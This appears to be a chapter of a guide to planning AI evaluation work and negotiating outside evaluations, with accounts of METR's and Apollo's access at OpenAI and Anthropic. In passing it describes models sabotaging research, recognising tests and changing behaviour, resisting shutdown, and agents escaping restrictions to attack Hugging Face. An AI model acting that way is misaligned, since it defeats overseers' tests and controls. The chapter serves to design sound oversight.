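An agile team chooses a small set of tasks for the next few weeks, does them, reviews the results and chooses again. A rolling plan applies the same idea to longer periods. The team plans the next month in detail and later months only in outline, then adds detail as each month approaches. For the sabotage test, the plan might list daily tasks for two weeks, experiments for the following month, and only research questions after that.

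If the team discovers that it is going in the wrong direction, it has usually wasted only one cycle. But a team can make sensible decisions every two weeks and still have no usable test after six months, so it also needs a limit on the whole project. Short cycles may also favour small tasks. *Managing the Work* warns that AI tools that set a team's priorities may do the same, because closing many small issues produces more visible output than solving a few deep problems.

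The guide also recommends a short written report with three headings: progress, plans and problems. People read the first two before the meeting and use the meeting to discuss the problems. In the guide's teaching example, a team member is stuck on a software fault for two days because he is afraid that mentioning it will make him look incapable. Once his manager knows, they fix it in 30 minutes. The reports work only if people can admit to problems safely. This is especially important for an evaluation team, because a tester who hides a broken scoring program can cause a false result as well as a delay.

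Some teams also limit work in progress, the number of tasks open at once. By Little's law, the average time from starting a task to finishing it equals the number of open tasks divided by the number finished per week, provided both are steady. If a red team has 12 leads under investigation and finishes two a week, each takes six weeks on average. If it limits itself to four leads and still finishes two a week, the average falls to two weeks.

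The other leads are still waiting, so the limit alone does not reduce the total delay after they are discovered. It helps because people switch between tasks less often and the team can choose each new lead based on its latest findings. If the limit is too low, however, people will sit idle while they wait for computing time or permission to use a model. A sensible limit is slightly above the number of people, adjusted if work piles up or staff run out of things to do.

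### Time boxes and gates

A **time box** is a fixed amount of time to work on a question, after which the team decides whether to continue. Google gives the example of spending two weeks finding out whether suitable data is available, then two weeks on a simple model, and two more on a neural network if the simple model fails. A time box limits how much time the team can lose on a bad idea. It is not an estimate of when an idea will work, so a manager should not add up three time boxes and promise a result at the end.

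A **gate** is a decision point where work continues, changes or stops based on stated evidence. In a stage-gate process, a project goes through a series of gates and usually receives more money after each one. The team developing the sabotage test could start with two weeks on scoring. An engineer would take 40 transcripts of ordinary research work and plant sabotage in 20 of them. Two reviewers would have to identify at least 16 of the 20, with no more than two false alarms. If they succeeded, the developer would pay for a realistic environment. If they failed, the team would have to propose a different way of scoring or stop.

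Even a good gate makes mistakes. Suppose 30% of proposed test designs are sound, and a two-week trial passes 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Of 100 designs, 38 would pass, and 24 of those would be sound. The trial would raise the share of sound designs from 30% to 63%, but it would also reject six sound ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the next stage costs. A developer about to spend a few thousand dollars could use a lenient gate, while one about to hire dozens of testers should use a strict one.

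Before the work begins, the team should write down what evidence each gate requires, as it should with the rule for interpreting a test's results. Allowing one extension is useful if the team can explain what it has learned and what it would do differently, but without a limit on extensions, the gate only serves to review progress.

### How the LSST software team combined the two

The team that built the software for the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope (LSST) in Chile, now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, had to combine agile development with formal control. It needed to invent some of its image-processing methods, but the US National Science Foundation required it to use earned value as a condition of funding. *Data Management Project Management Guide* (Becla, Economou and colleagues, 2016) sets out how the team's managers were to do both.

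The long-term plan had about 100 large packages, each with staff, a start date and a duration. Every six months, managers turned parts of these packages into "epics", typically a few months of work for one developer. Teams divided the epics into smaller "stories", which they worked through in month-long cycles. As they marked stories as done in their ordinary task-tracking software, the project's central system credited them with earned value. If work was behind schedule or over cost by more than $100,000 or 10%, the manager had to explain the cause and the remedy. The guide treats such variances as normal, but the same explanation month after month as a sign of bad planning.

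Becla and colleagues acknowledge that this system does not naturally fit research, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen. Managers therefore gave each research question a fixed amount of time, based on the staff available. At the end, the researchers had to deliver a summary of their work in a form agreed at the start. The plan was also supposed to include a fallback, whenever possible, where the telescope's software depended on speculative research.

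Other rules dealt with change:

- A "bucket" held time for work that was sure to arise in an unknown form, such as fixing bugs. The guide expected bugs and maintenance to take no more than about 30% of the developer time available for scheduling.
- Managers could, with permission, plan the second three months of a cycle after seeing how the first three had gone.
- A board had to approve any change to an epic that had not started. Nobody could move a start date that had already passed, so a team could not erase a delay by rewriting the plan.
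- If an epic became obsolete, the team could abandon it and still receive its full planned value, as long as it recorded the work that had established this.

The last rule solves the problem of the four worthless environments, because the team would lose nothing by stopping. It could also hide careless planning, and the guide says abandoned work should be exceptional. The rule for research has a similar weakness, because a project earned its full value when the summary arrived, whether or not the research had succeeded. If every study failed but every summary was on time, the schedule variance would be zero. An evaluation programme that copies this system therefore needs someone who reads the summaries and can change the plan.

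Kolatch (2022) describes a comparable arrangement for NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, where tools and automation partly shielded software developers from the agency's reporting requirements. Evaluation teams could easily borrow this idea by having researchers record their work once, in the system they already use, and having the programme manager produce the reports.

The observatory's later cost and schedule figures are a poor test of the software team's methods, because they cover the whole project. In *Continued Cost and Schedule Increases for Major Facilities Projects in Construction* (2022), GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that the National Science Foundation had approved a revised plan that added $98 million to the observatory's cost. GAO blamed the pandemic and other factors for the problems across the foundation's construction projects. It later reported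 that, as of July 2025, the estimated completion date was January 2026, ten months later than in its account of June 2024. The figures do show that a project can use earned value and still finish late and over budget.

The construction project was still publishing earned-value data in June 2025 (Rubin Observatory, 2025). Its funders do not require formal earned value for operations, and *Rubin Operations Work Management and Budget Planning* (O'Mullane, Blum and colleagues, 2021) describes a lighter system with detailed plans every six months and agile tools for tracking. The change suggests that the project used earned value largely because its funders required it, though the managers may have had other reasons for changing, since running an observatory is different work from building one.

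### Which uncertain step to try first

When several steps must all succeed, the order can matter more than the schedule. The sabotage test might need three things, which the team can attempt in any order:

| Step | Time | Chance of success | Chance of failure per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a realistic research environment | 8 weeks | 90% | 1.25% |
| Find a way to tell sabotage from honest mistakes | 2 weeks | 50% | 25% |
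| Obtain enough real research tasks from safety staff | 4 weeks | 80% | 5% |

Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, argues that researchers should begin with the step that gives them the most information for their time. If a step is going to fail, the team wants to know before it has spent weeks on the others. Many teams would instead begin with the environment, because they know how to build one.

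Assume that the team learns whether a step has worked only when it finishes, and that a failure ends the project. If it starts with scoring, then collects the tasks and builds the environment last, the expected time is:

2 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 8) = 7.2 weeks

The team always spends the first two weeks. It has a 50% chance of reaching the four-week step and a 40% chance of reaching the eight-week step. If it starts with the environment and leaves scoring until last, the expected time is:

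8 + (0.9 × 4) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 2) = 13.0 weeks

The project has a 36% chance of completing all three steps in either order, and takes 14 weeks if it succeeds. The better order therefore saves time only when the project fails. If the team had many similar projects and moved to the next after each failure, it would need an average of 20 weeks of work per success with the better order and 36 with the worse one.

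The general rule comes from comparing two neighbouring steps. Suppose step A takes *a* weeks and succeeds with probability *p*, while step B takes *b* weeks and succeeds with probability *q*. Doing A first takes *a* + *pb* weeks on average, and doing B first takes *b* + *qa*. A should come first if (1 − *p*)/*a* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*b*, meaning that its chance of failure per week is higher. Steinhardt considers comparing expected times impractical for long lists, because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. But if the steps are independent, swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected time spent on the others, so a team can sort the whole list by this ratio, highest first.

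Steinhardt's own shortcut assumes that a failure could appear at any moment during a step. A step that takes time *t* and has a chance *p* of success then has a failure rate of −ln(*p*)/*t*, and the step with the highest rate goes first. This gives the same order for the sabotage test, but the two rules can give different orders when the steps are close. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The easy task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but the hard one should, by a small margin, if they can appear at any time.

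The probabilities in such a plan are guesses, but the best order often stays the same when they change. In the sabotage example, scoring should stay first unless its chance of success is above 90%. A bigger problem is that research steps are rarely independent. For example, the right way to score sabotage may depend on the environment, so a team that perfects the scoring first might have to redo it.

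Steinhardt recommends running a quick check on every step before completing any of them. The team could spend two days on a crude version of the environment and see whether the model remarks that it is in a test. It could also temporarily replace a difficult part with a shortcut. For instance, someone who knows where the sabotage is could score the first runs by hand. If the test gives no useful result even with this scoring, the team has no reason to develop an automatic scorer.

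He also warns against dismissing a whole approach after one version of it fails. If the model recognised the environment because the files had unrealistic names, the team can rename them. But if the giveaway was that no company would give an AI system that much access, every design that grants the same access has the same flaw. The summary at the end of a time box should therefore explain why the attempt failed, so that the next team knows what to avoid.

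Steinhardt reports making little research progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, then finishing a project every four months on average. He made other changes at the same time, so his experience is weak evidence. *Exploit or Explore?*, an economic study of how scientific laboratories divide their resources, gives broader support for spending effort on gaining information. Its simulations suggest that the laboratories' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored uncertain projects. The size of the benefit may be different for evaluation teams, because the dangers they find or miss are much harder to count than publications.

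### One approach at a time, or several at once

A team with several ideas for the same step can try them in parallel. If three independent approaches each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one works is about 66%.

If each attempt takes one person four weeks, three people working in parallel can have the answer in four weeks, using 12 person-weeks. One person trying the approaches in turn and stopping at the first success has the same 66% chance. This takes only 8.8 person-weeks on average, but it could last 12 weeks. The extra work of parallel attempts is easier to justify when a release date is near, because speed matters more.

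This calculation changes if the approaches can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model recognises any staged research task, which would defeat all three approaches, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance of working. Each approach still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works drops from 66% to 52.5%. Trying the approaches in sequence lets the team learn from each failure. If the lessons raised the chance of success to 45% on the second attempt and 60% on the third, the chance that at least one works would be 85%.

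*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compares these two strategies in a simulation. The simulation represents a project as a search across a landscape, where each position is a possible solution and its height is the payoff. The simulated team improves its solution through small changes, so it can get stuck on a minor hill if the landscape is rugged. The landscape becomes more rugged as the parts of the project interact more. In some versions, the team is also unaware of some factors that affect the payoff, which Sommer and Loch call unforeseeable uncertainty. They varied the complexity, whether there were unknown factors, and the costs of learning and of parallel trials.

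More complex projects called for more parallel trials when there were no unknown factors, but when there were, the best number of trials could fall as complexity grew because the trials became less informative. Trial and error did better than parallel trials when there were unknown factors and the team could not test its solutions realistically enough to reveal their true performance.

*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) later tested such predictions on 58 start-ups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was sufficient when uncertainty and complexity were both low. Trial and error had the highest potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When complexity was high as well, parallel attempts were better, but only if the company could wait to choose between them until it knew how each performed in the market. The sample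 is small, and the companies chose their own strategies, so differences in money or management might explain part of the result. Even so, the result is consistent with the simulation's finding that parallel attempts depend on a trustworthy way to choose the best one.

Trying several approaches in parallel works well when a team can check which ones succeeded. An elicitation engineer can run five harnesses on the same practice tasks and keep the one with the highest score, and a red team can usually confirm that a jailbreak works. But a team with three designs for a sabotage test has no confirmed cases of real sabotage to test them on. It could train a model to sabotage research and see which design catches it, but that model might behave differently from one that developed the tendency by itself. Until the team has a better check, it will probably learn more by improving one design and investigating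 each failure than by building three and choosing the most convincing one.

### Forecasts from past projects

A team that can't list a project's tasks can still estimate the project's length from how long similar ones took. Suppose the team's last ten new tests took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6 and 4.0 times as long as it had estimated. The median is 1.45, so the team should raise an eight-week estimate for the next test to about 12 weeks.

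To promise a date with more confidence, the team has to look at its worst overruns. If the next project resembles the previous ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of overrunning by more than any of them. A team that wants to be about 90% sure should therefore allow for the largest of those overruns, which was four times the estimate, or 32 weeks here. The wide gap between 12 and 32 weeks may be unwelcome, but it fairly reflects the team's record and may persuade the leaders to pay for a fallback.

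The record also needs to include projects that the team abandoned. If the team finished ten tests and gave up on two others, about one project in six produced no test, and no extension of the deadline would cover that possibility.

This method requires keeping the original estimates unchanged. Developers on the LSST project were supposed to keep each task's original estimate and record the actual effort beside it, so that they could learn from the difference. *Managing the Work* adds that people's first few estimates should be used only for learning, because nobody estimates well without practice. Past projects are also a poor guide if the work has changed. A team that starts using AI agents to write its test environments may finish that part much faster but still need just as long to decide whether a test measures the right thing.

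### Matching methods to the work

The case for using these methods in AI evaluation rests largely on analogy with telescopes, supercomputer software, start-ups and machine-learning products. The analogy is weakest where a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, because software for processing telescope images does not behave differently when astronomers inspect it. *Complexity uncertainty reduction strategies and project performance* assumes that a planning strategy improves results only if it matches the kind of complexity in the project. The study of Shanghai start-ups gives modest support to that assumption, which is also the most useful guide for an evaluation programme.

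Repeatable testing suits formal project control because the team knows the tasks in advance. The team can use a critical path, forecasts from earlier rounds, and a simple form of earned value. A small team doesn't need full cost accounting, since a weekly count of planned and finished transcripts gives most of the warning that work is falling behind. Reviewers should have some unscheduled time, perhaps half a day a week, to follow up anything strange. Without it, the pressure to keep up with the count will make them less likely to report oddities.

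When developing new tests, the programme should set time boxes and gates, start with the steps that carry the most risk per week, and plan only the next month in detail. Leaders should judge a time box by what the team learned as well as what it built. If a release decision depends on the new test, the plan also needs a fallback. For example, the developer could decide in advance that if the sabotage test is not ready by the release date, its own staff may not use the model for safety research until the test is ready. That would keep people from using an unfinished test to argue that the model is safe.

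Open-ended search needs a fixed budget, regular reviews and a limit on the number of open leads. Several people should search separately at first, since this makes them less likely to share blind spots and they can check most of their findings directly. The manager should not award earned value for closing leads, because the quickest way to close a lead is to dismiss it. A time box of a few days is useful for each lead, but the person who found the lead should be able to argue for an extension.

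One team can run all three kinds of work if it divides its time in advance. The team of six described earlier has about 300 working days in a quarter, and testing for two releases takes 120 of them. It might give 100 days to new tests and 50 to open-ended search, and keep 30 in reserve to follow up what the search finds. If the search finds nothing that needs the reserve, the team can spend those days repairing old tests. If a serious finding needs 60 days, the manager can take the other 30 from the new tests with the least promising results so far, and tell their owners that stopping was a planning decision, not their failure.

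## Working with outside evaluators

A developer knows its own models better than anyone else, but it also has an interest in good results. Outside evaluators can offset that interest only if they have enough access to reach their own conclusions and can publish unwelcome ones. Their access and freedom to publish depend on the agreement they sign before work starts, so a programme manager should plan its terms as carefully as the tests.

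### What outsiders are for

The Frontier Model Forum, in its report on third-party assessments, describes three uses for outsiders: confirming a result, testing a claim with an independent method, and supplying missing expertise. Suppose a developer runs the extortion test described earlier and concludes that its model cannot take control of a company's file server. An evaluator hired to confirm this would read the transcripts and repeat some of the 120 attempts. One hired to test the claim independently would build its own networks and harness. A former ransomware investigator could supply expertise, but would be most useful at the start, when the team was writing the threat model.

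Repeating the attempts on the same 12 networks would repeat any flaw in their design, so it cannot replace an independent method. The investigator who helped write the threat model would be a poor choice to judge it.

The forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, while those near or above it might benefit from independent methods as well. But the developer's own tests determine how far from the threshold a model appears to be. If those tests miss an ability, the developer will rely on confirmation alone when it also needs independent methods. The developer should therefore occasionally ask outsiders to test an apparently safe model in their own way.

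Evaluators who confirm a developer's results usually repeat only those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The developer and evaluator should agree beforehand what to do if their results differ. Suppose the alarm threshold is 60% on a set of 200 questions, and the model gets 116 right (58%) in the developer's run and 122 (61%) in the evaluator's. If the model has an even chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and always gives the same answers to the rest, two correctly conducted runs will differ by six or more correct answers about one time in five. Averaging ten runs would reduce the typical random error from about three questions to one, which is better than arguing over which run to believe.

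### Forms of outside evaluation

| Form | What the outsiders receive | What they can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | Remote access to the model, sometimes without safeguards or with its raw reasoning | How the model performs on their own tests | They see little of its training or of how employees use it |
| Review of methods | Test designs, scoring rules and sample results | Whether a test measures what the developer claims | They can miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test |
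| Review of a risk report | The developer's safety argument and the evidence for it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from practice |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, records and staff, usually on site | Whether the developer's practices support its claims | It takes a lot of staff time and exposes more secrets |

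A single project can combine several forms. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by testing the final model and a "railfree" version remotely, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's key claims.

Asking outsiders to review a developer's methods makes sense when they cannot run the experiment themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the company's "High" level of ability in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the main developers have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and spent several weeks sharing the results and methods with outside reviewers. It changed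 the experiment in response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Other developers should also publish their responses to reviewers, so that readers can judge whether the rejected advice mattered.

OpenAI has also asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on helpful-only models. The experts scored how much each model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This gets specialist judgement quickly, but experts can misjudge novices, as they did before the laboratory trial described earlier.

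Reviewers of a risk report look for faults in reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists several common ones, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, selecting favourable data, and being overconfident about what attackers cannot do.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) compares embedded assessments to inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors work on site. Evaluators on site can pursue an unexpected finding immediately, and the developer can protect sensitive material better than if it sent the material elsewhere. But the evaluators may also come across secrets unrelated to their work, or evidence of wrongdoing that exposes the developer to legal action. The developer can reduce the risk to its secrets by limiting what evaluators take off site and by requiring a cooling-off period in their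 contracts. Its interest in hiding wrongdoing is much less legitimate than its interest in protecting trade secrets.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The agreement should name the claims, models and dates that the assessment covers, and say who can extend it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI limits Apollo Research's access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. A narrow scope helps both sides prepare, but it can stop evaluators from following a problem into another model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators receive any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. Transluce has a weaker right at OpenAI, because it can ask for more but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's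 refusals, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree.

The choice of model versions affects what evaluators can publish as well as what they can test. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, a model's outputs are confidential if the model is not publicly available on the proposed publication date. An evaluator who found a problem in an unreleased model could therefore wait to publish until the model's release, although OpenAI would still review the publication. If the company never releases the model, the public might not learn of the problem for years. The agreement should at least let evaluators describe a serious problem in general terms without naming the model.

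Outside evaluators need a developer's internal records to answer some questions. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of the AI safety group Palisade Research said that only these records can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. A model trained on the test could score perfectly and still resist shutdown elsewhere.

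Access to records can also determine whether evaluators can use what employees tell them. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that some training data went missing, for example, Apollo can report the gap if it can find it in the records. If Apollo cannot see those records and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, it can report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. An evaluator negotiating such a rule should ask for access to the records it would need to check what employees are likely to tell it.

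To judge how much work went into an assessment, readers need to know how many people took part as well as how long it lasted. Six people working full time for four months provide about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The dates also affect how much time is available for testing. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so they include Christmas and New Year. If setting up accounts, holidays and writing the report each take a week, only three weeks are left for testing. As with release tests, the agreement should count only days with working access and set aside separate time for the report.

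Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable, since a rival's former employee might pass secrets to that rival, but a developer could also use screening to exclude a well-informed critic. The agreement should list the permitted grounds for refusal, require a written reason for each one, and allow the evaluator to publish how many people the developer rejected.

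Developers usually want to review a report before publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would also leave editorial control with the evaluator and give the developer only a narrow right to redact.

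*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. This delay is sensible for a working attack that others could copy, but it should have a fixed limit, such as 30 days. Otherwise the developer could postpone publication by postponing the repair.

Finally, someone other than the developer's project manager has to be able to settle disputes. Transluce can take a disagreement from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so OpenAI's directors will see anything withheld from the public. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should eventually be able to go to a government body if the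 board fails to act on a serious danger.

### AEF-1

Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. A shared standard makes reports easier to compare. Otherwise, one evaluator might disclose that the developer approved its staff while another that accepted the same condition does not, and readers could wrongly conclude that the second is more independent.

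A minimum standard may also help evaluators negotiate. A small organisation can refuse a bad term more easily if it can point to a rule that its competitors follow, but this won't work if the developer can find a competitor that ignores the rule.

A reference to AEF-1 does not prove that evaluators had all the access they needed. Transluce is using the standard in a project where it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. A programme that commissions outside work should therefore publish the main conditions in full beside the results: what the evaluator requested and received, who paid, who approved the staff, and who could change or remove text.

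### How METR assessed four companies

METR organised its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about their abilities, their use and monitoring inside the company, and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
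3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.
5. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments, then published the report.

The companies could restrict the facts that METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR had less freedom when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve that evaluation, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality, and it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Evaluators' rights may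 not grow with each project, so readers should check the terms behind each report.

The most serious weakness of the four-company process was that a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the disclosures. If five companies joined such a review and one left after receiving an alarming private report, the public would read about the other four and not know that the worst case was missing. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but the published list of participants cannot rule it out. The obvious remedy is to announce the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

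Redactions were another weakness, because METR told readers about a removal only when it judged, case by case, that the information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of these choices. That candour makes the report more useful, but readers still can't learn from it which company has the weakest protections.

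Another team could copy the process but state how many items each company removed, even if none affected the conclusions. It could also define, before the work starts, which facts every company must allow it to publish. Otherwise, the most secretive company may determine how much readers learn about all of them.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, according to Charnock and colleagues.

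Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees is a vague standard, because employees do not all have the same access. An accountant at an AI company may know nothing about training, while a senior researcher can read the code and start experiments. Charnock and colleagues propose a useful definition, under which evaluators would have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. According to Mother Jones, METR described the ideal similarly in October, as access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

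METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March testing part of the company's system for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with the terms the evaluators disclosed.

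| Evaluator | Task | Time and access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site, without payment; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; selected evaluations and many past transcripts | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research | Assess four claims about whether models subvert their controls | Six people for four months; relevant training code and data, records of what training rewarded, and intermediate checkpoints; two public reports | It can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others |
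| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records from that run; METR chooses its own priorities within agreed limits | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

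Transluce reviews the tests more than the models. If it finds that OpenAI's evaluations are good at catching deception, the results of those evaluations will be more credible, but the finding will not show that the next model is honest.

Goodfire mainly supplies expertise that helps OpenAI improve its models. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be very useful, but it should not count as a fourth independent assessment of OpenAI's safety.

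The agreements also leave a gap in testing the restrictions on agents. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions and permissions it gives them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four projects concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None is mainly about whether agents can get past their restrictions, even though OpenAI's agents did so before they attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator with access to the test environments could look for ways out of them before a model finds one.

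The projects are also temporary. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because the models and the systems around them change quickly. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's agreements do not meet Altman's pledge under either definition of employee-like access. ITPro reports that the company offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and Transluce says it does not have employee-like access. thezvi welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators but considers the pledge unfulfilled. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's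 pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's four outside evaluators have very narrow access. She told NPR that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She wants evaluators to interview employees because employees can tell them what they are missing.

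Slack messages would serve a similar purpose, since an employee who writes "the monitor crashed again" to a colleague may never put it in a formal document. Full access would also expose private conversations and business plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could instead let evaluators search the channels used by the teams under review, which would give them most of the useful evidence with much less loss of privacy.

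Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what evaluators examine or set different terms for each of them. The complaint about different terms is weaker, because a review of test methods and a study of a training run need different material. But OpenAI's control over the scope is a real problem. For example, METR had proposed a broader assessment, so OpenAI cannot attribute the narrower scope to a lack of ideas from the evaluator. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for narrowing the scope, but outsiders cannot judge them unless the company explains what it refused and why.

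OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally.

This answers the complaint that useful experts might be missing from the list. It does not help an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence, because if someone not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who fears a manager's reaction would probably stay silent. A better rule would let any employee speak to the evaluators privately about safety, while preventing the evaluators from publishing trade secrets.

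The fear of retaliation grew after October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak described Altman's pledge as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

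In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as a sign that letting AI companies regulate themselves is dangerous. The timing alone does not prove that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping evaluators or raising concerns. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly, whatever the reason for them. They also show the risk of relying on one contact, who may leave during an assessment. An agreement should name at least two contacts, protect employees who answer evaluators' questions honestly, and let evaluators report if the developer removes a contact during their work.

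### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, directly or by subsidising their use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some evaluators decline. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have provided access and tokens. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and office space.

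An organisation that evaluates without a fee has to find the money elsewhere. If six evaluators each earn $300,000 a year, four months of their time costs $600,000 before travel, management or computing. A rule against payment could therefore leave the work to a few groups with generous donors.

A fee can influence an evaluator even if it does not depend on the result. If an evaluator earned $2 million a year from each of three developers, losing one of them over a harsh report would cut its income by a third. Developers could instead pay into a shared fund, and an independent board could choose the evaluators and set their fees. A developer could then no longer punish an evaluator by taking its business elsewhere, but it could still refuse to give the evaluator access.

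Even unpaid evaluators may soften their work to protect their relationships with AI companies. METR took no money from the companies in its risk report, yet it still softened some choices for this reason. It can avoid this dependence by testing models that anyone can download. Its list of evaluations includes three with no company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR needed nobody's permission for these tests, but it had no access to the companies' internal records.

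### Is access or capacity the tighter limit?

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, emphasises the shortage of evaluators. It argues that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people have expertise in both AI and a field such as biology. Critics of the November agreements place more emphasis on what developers refuse to share.

Limited access and a shortage of evaluators both constrain outside evaluation, but they affect different kinds of work. A few experts can read a safety policy, check answers to a questionnaire or review a test design in days or weeks, so a developer that withholds the documents cannot blame a shortage of evaluators. Access was also the tighter limit when OpenAI agreed to less than METR had proposed.

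Evaluators' capacity matters more once a developer gives them access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so many transcripts that they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Limited access also held them back, because they could not query the model involved. If six developers each wanted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators. METR named only 25 technical staff in November, and they have other work.

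Demand for outside evaluators is likely to grow. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for qualified independent evaluators, and that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Training new evaluators takes time, so developers should widen access and help pay for training at the same time.

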